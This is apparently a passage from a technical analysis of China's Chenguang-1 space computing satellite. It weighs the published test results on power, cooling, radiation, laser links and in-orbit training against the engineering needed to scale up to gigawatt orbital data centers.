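The satellite's main purpose was to test new power and cooling hardware for space data centers, Song Jie (2026) reported on launch day in *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨*. Its computer is a commercial server with eight cards. A small camera gives it pictures of the Earth to work on.

The solar array concentrates sunlight on small cells and feeds a power line, or bus, at 270 volts. Most satellites run theirs at 28 to 100 volts. Delivering 6 kilowatts takes 214 amps at 28 volts but only 22 at 270. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so a high-voltage satellite can use much thinner wire. Zhang Shancong told the conference in November that no other spacecraft in orbit has a higher bus voltage. High voltage can cause sparking, because the thin, electrically charged gas at this altitude conducts current between exposed parts. At 270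 volts, a 100-kilowatt module would carry 370 amps and a gigawatt center 3.7 million, so a large center would need either a higher voltage or a separate power supply in every module.

The satellite also has a laser terminal, electric thrusters and a language model that monitors its condition. The model is a light version of Huashan (华山), which the Xi'an company Zhongke Tianta trained on orbital mechanics and satellite operations. It reads data from the satellite's equipment, diagnoses faults, tries to predict new ones and writes reports for the ground crew, according to Li Yuan (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*. People on the ground do most of this work today, and having them do it for thousands of modules would be very expensive. Zhongke Tianta planned to keep training the model in orbit on the satellite's data.

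| Part | Question for the test | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating solar array | Does it stay aimed at the sun and keep its output? | Peak power of 6 kilowatts |
| 270-volt bus | Does it run for months without sparking? | The voltage |
| Graphene radiator | How much heat does it shed, and at what temperature? | A rating of 500 watts per square meter |
| Eight-card server | Do commercial cards work and survive in orbit? | Six models run, no hours or error counts |
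| Laser terminal | How fast and how reliable is the link? | No data rate |
| Electric thrusters | Can they hold and change the orbit? | No results |
| Huashan model | Does it catch faults before the ground crew does? | No record of faults found or missed |

### The November conference

On 27 November 2026, the Astro-future Institute announced that the satellite had completed its planned tests and opened it to outside users. Its operators had checked the spacecraft, power supply, computer and cooling system, and Zhang said the satellite was running stably. According to the Beijing News, they had also run four specialized and two general AI models on it for customers that included China Mobile's research institute, Zhongke Tianta and a Spacety institute in Changsha. The work included inference (answering queries with trained models), training, and communication between the satellite and the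 ground.

The solar array and radiator both unfolded, the server survived the launch, and several customers ran their models on it. These results are useful because a first satellite can easily fail at any of those steps.

But none of the press accounts gives a chip temperature, an average power, the server's running hours or the number of errors. In July, the Beijing Daily reported that the institute would release test results "in due course" (适时). The People's Daily account published after the conference lists the same completed tasks and no measurements. Companies often keep such data private, so its absence doesn't mean that the results were bad, but a bank or a rival engineer can't check them.

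Opening the satellite to customers may help, because they will see how often their jobs fail or slow down. Zhang expects the problems they find to help improve the design of later satellites.

### What the few numbers imply

Six kilowatts from 400 kilograms is 15 watts per kilogram, or 67 kilograms per kilowatt, which is heavier than Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, a gigawatt system would weigh about 67,000 tonnes. Launching it at the current Chinese price of 40,000 yuan per kilogram would cost almost 2.7 trillion yuan, about 46 times the company's bank credit.

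The figure somewhat overstates the power available for computing, since 6 kilowatts is the peak for the whole satellite and the computer gets only part of it. It also understates what a larger satellite could achieve, because the camera, thrusters and control electronics that a small test satellite needs would take up a smaller share of a larger one's weight. Better design can save weight too. Hu reported that AI-assisted design and 3D printing gave Zhejiang Lab's A-04 satellite, which flew on the same rocket, 80 percent fewer components and cut its weight by 30 percent. A similar weight saving would raise Chenguang-1 to about 21 watts per kilogram. The second-generation satellite planned for 2027 needs a larger gain to reach even the 25 watts per kilogram that Turyshev assumes.

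Zhang's figure for the radiator, 500 watts per square meter, is three times what the space station's radiators shed and less than half of what SpaceX expects from AI1. At Zhang's rate, Chenguang-1 needs 12 square meters to shed 6 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would take 2 square kilometers. How hard the figure is to reach depends on whether one or both faces of the panel radiate, which Zhang didn't say. If both do, the panel can shed that much heat at roughly 10 to 25 °C, allowing for some heat absorbed from the sun and Earth. If only one does, the panel has to run at about 60 °C, close to the limit for the coolant in a data center.

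Another gap is that Chenguang-1 probably ran almost all of its tests in unbroken sunlight. It launched from Jiuquan at 07:33 Beijing time, or about 06:15 local solar time. Rockets bound for near-polar orbits leave Jiuquan heading south, so the satellite crosses the equator southbound around dawn and northbound around dusk. In this version of the dawn-dusk orbit, the yearly eclipse season falls around the June solstice, so Chenguang-1 probably arrived near the end of one. During its first full season, which should start around May 2027, its batteries and radiator will have to cope with up to 19 minutes of darkness on every orbit.

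### What others have flown

The largest earlier experiment is the 5-POPS group of 12 satellites from May 2025. Zhejiang Lab counts the group as the start of its Three-Body constellation, and Guoxing Aerospace counts it as the start of its own constellation. After nearly nine months of tests, the satellites had 10 AI models on board and working links between them, according to EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). 反熵 reported that the team had by then linked six of the 12, and that a shared operating system assigned work and storage across them. Chenguang-1 flies alone, so it has no comparable network.

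In November 2025, Guoxing announced that it had uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 language model to its satellites. The model completed whole reasoning tasks in orbit, according to China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026). In April 2026, a system that uses models in orbit to control software agents or machines on the ground passed 19 technical tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to Deng's *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (2026). Both results show that ground users can get answers from a satellite. Neither report gives the cost per answer or the number of users the system can serve at once.

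The eight satellites that Guoxing launched on 14 October 2026 are supposed to go further by testing the training of large AI models, fast laser links, a liquid cooling system of about 10 kilowatts and large unfolding radiators, which Deng lists as experiments still to come. The Beijing News report *6颗算力卫星发射升空 星瀚聚能太阳翼电池阵批量交付入轨* (2026) says six of the eight have solar panels of just over 4 square meters each. At the 19.5 percent efficiency of the maker's first-generation cells, each would produce about 1.1 kilowatts. A 10-kilowatt cooling system would have to be on one of the other two satellites, run at a small fraction of its capacity, or work in short bursts from a battery.

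The same manufacturer's earlier silicon cells, on the Lingxi-03 satellite, lost less than 5 percent of their output in 24 months. Forethought assumes that silicon cells lose about 8 percent a year. If the lower rate held at Orbital Chenguang's altitude, where radiation may be stronger, a gigawatt would need about 5.8 square kilometers of panels instead of Forethought's 8.1.

The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) has the most experience running an orbital computing service. Its computing cloud uses seven ground stations and has supported orbital tests for more than 60 institutions, according to Xinhua. Users submit tasks, and the system loads them onto a satellite, runs and monitors them, and returns the results. Chenguang-1 is only starting to offer this kind of service. Cai Yongxiang of Beijing's science commission told the November conference that the city's two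 orbital test platforms had served more than 100 users, the Beijing Youth Daily reported. Very few of those can be Chenguang-1's, since the conference reports name only three of its customers and the satellite had just opened to the public.

Starcloud has run an Nvidia H100 in orbit, showing that a top-class chip can work there. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* treats this as evidence that demanding AI work is feasible in space, but leaves cost, operation and long-term viability open. One working chip is good evidence of feasibility, but an investor can't use it to estimate how many of a thousand chips would still work after five years.

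### Radiation and the life of a card

Besides flipping bits in a chip's memory, a single particle can switch on an unwanted current path that burns out the chip unless the operator cuts the power quickly. Over the years, the accumulated radiation dose also makes transistors leak current and slow down. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, and software can save its progress regularly and restart after a crash.

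Tests on the ground give some reason for optimism. For their Suncatcher paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to show irregularities at an absorbed radiation dose of 2,000 rad, nearly three times what they expected a shielded chip to receive in five years at an altitude slightly below Orbital Chenguang's. Commercial servers have also run AI tasks on the International Space Station, although astronauts there can reach a broken machine.

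Specially made chips are a slower alternative. Researchers at Fudan University tested electronics made from a semiconductor one atomic layer thick, the first such system shown to work in space, according to the university's *China's radiation-tolerant 2D system could revolutionize space electronics* (2026). It is far simpler than an AI card with billions of transistors. The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center's list of ten achievements of the year, reported in 东方财富网's *太空算力2026年度十大成果发布 涵盖激光通信、抗辐照芯片等* (2026), also includes a radiation-resistant AI processor but gives no speed or flight record for it.

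Chenguang-1 has too few cards to show soon how often they fail in orbit. Between its launch and the conference, its eight cards spent 126 days in orbit, or about 2.8 card-years in total. At the 9 percent annual loss that Forethought assumes, the expected number of failures is only 0.25. Even if no card failed, we could only conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average rate is below about one failure per card per year. The 12 satellites from 2025 have accumulated more than 18 satellite-years and could give a much better estimate if their owners published the number of failures.

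### Repair without a repair crew

So far, operators have demonstrated repair by software. Engineers on the ground can replace programs and update parts of an AI model on the server carried by BUPT's second satellite. In January 2026, a Chinese Academy of Sciences team doubled the speed of a laser link on the AIRSAT-02 satellite, from 60 to 120 gigabits per second, by reprogramming it in orbit. In an article that gives both examples, 反熵 argues that without this flexibility each computing satellite would be an expensive single-purpose machine.

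Huashan's fault warnings could make such repairs quicker. If the model detects that one card is getting hotter, the operators can move that card's work to the other seven before it fails. But if Huashan runs on the same server, it will fail when the server does, so the satellite still needs a separate, simpler system to report on its condition.

None of these projects has reported replacing a broken part. The accounts of Chenguang-1 mention no docking port or robot arm, so the satellite can't test the assembly that the large centers depend on. With no way to replace a card, Chenguang-1 would lose an eighth of its computing power each time one failed.

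### Links, and the work that suits them

AIRSAT-02 also gave the clearest measurement of a link to the ground. Its longest continuous laser transmission lasted 108 seconds and delivered 12.656 terabits, or almost 1.6 terabytes. The link averaged 117 gigabits per second, close to its full speed. A busy Earth-observation satellite still can't send down everything it records at that rate, and clouds can block the laser.

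For image analysis, the satellite can avoid most of that traffic. S·AIDC-1, the September 2026 satellite also known as Supercomputing-1, should cut the time between taking a picture and getting an answer from hours to minutes, according to Yicai's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space*. Xie Lina, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Hu that a linked network could cut the time for disaster warnings to seconds. At the November conference, the institute also released SUICE, a language model that answers plain questions about satellite images, such as how many objects of a given kind are in a picture. It is unclear from the conference reports whether SUICE has run on Chenguang-1.

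Answering questions from people on the ground also needs little bandwidth. A question and its answer total perhaps 10 kilobytes, so a link of 120 gigabits per second could in principle carry 1.5 million such exchanges every second. If the model fits in one server, the cards that have to work closely together are all in that server. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told the Beijing Daily that Chenguang-1's server can run commonly used models for conversation and text processing. The difficulties are staying in contact with users and competing on price.

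Training is much harder because the cards have to exchange data constantly to keep the model in sync. In the simplest method, every server has a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After each step, the servers average the corrections they have calculated, one for every number in the model. For a model with 100 billion numbers, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a standard way of averaging them makes each server send about twice that. At 120 gigabits per second, sending 400 gigabytes takes 27 seconds, which adds up to a month of waiting over 100,000 steps. An H100 can send data to other cards in its server about 30 times as fast.

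Programmers can reduce the traffic with DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results. If the servers averaged their corrections every 500 steps, the month of waiting would shrink to about an hour and a half. Each group would still need enough chips and memory to train the whole model by itself, which for the largest models means far more than eight cards. But the method weakens the case for joining a million cards into one structure, since several smaller centers could share the work.

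The training on Chenguang-1 used a single server, so it doesn't test training across satellites. The most demanding traffic could stay inside the server, where the links are about as good as on the ground. A convincing test would be to split one training job between at least two satellites and publish how much longer it took than on the same cards in one room.

### From eight cards to a million

A million cards is 125,000 times as many as Chenguang-1 has. To get there by the end of 2035, Orbital Chenguang would have to double its number of cards 17 times, or about once every six and a half months for nine years. The first constellation would be a fairly small step, since its 200 kilowatts would support about 270 cards at Chenguang-1's 750 watts per card.

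Rare faults also become frequent at that size. If each card had one uncorrectable memory error a year, Chenguang-1 would have one about every six and a half weeks, and its operators could restart the job by hand. A center with a million cards would have one every 32 seconds. Each error would spoil a few answers at most if the cards were handling separate requests. But if they were all training one model in step, each error could force all of them to reload the last saved copy, and the next error would often come before they had finished.
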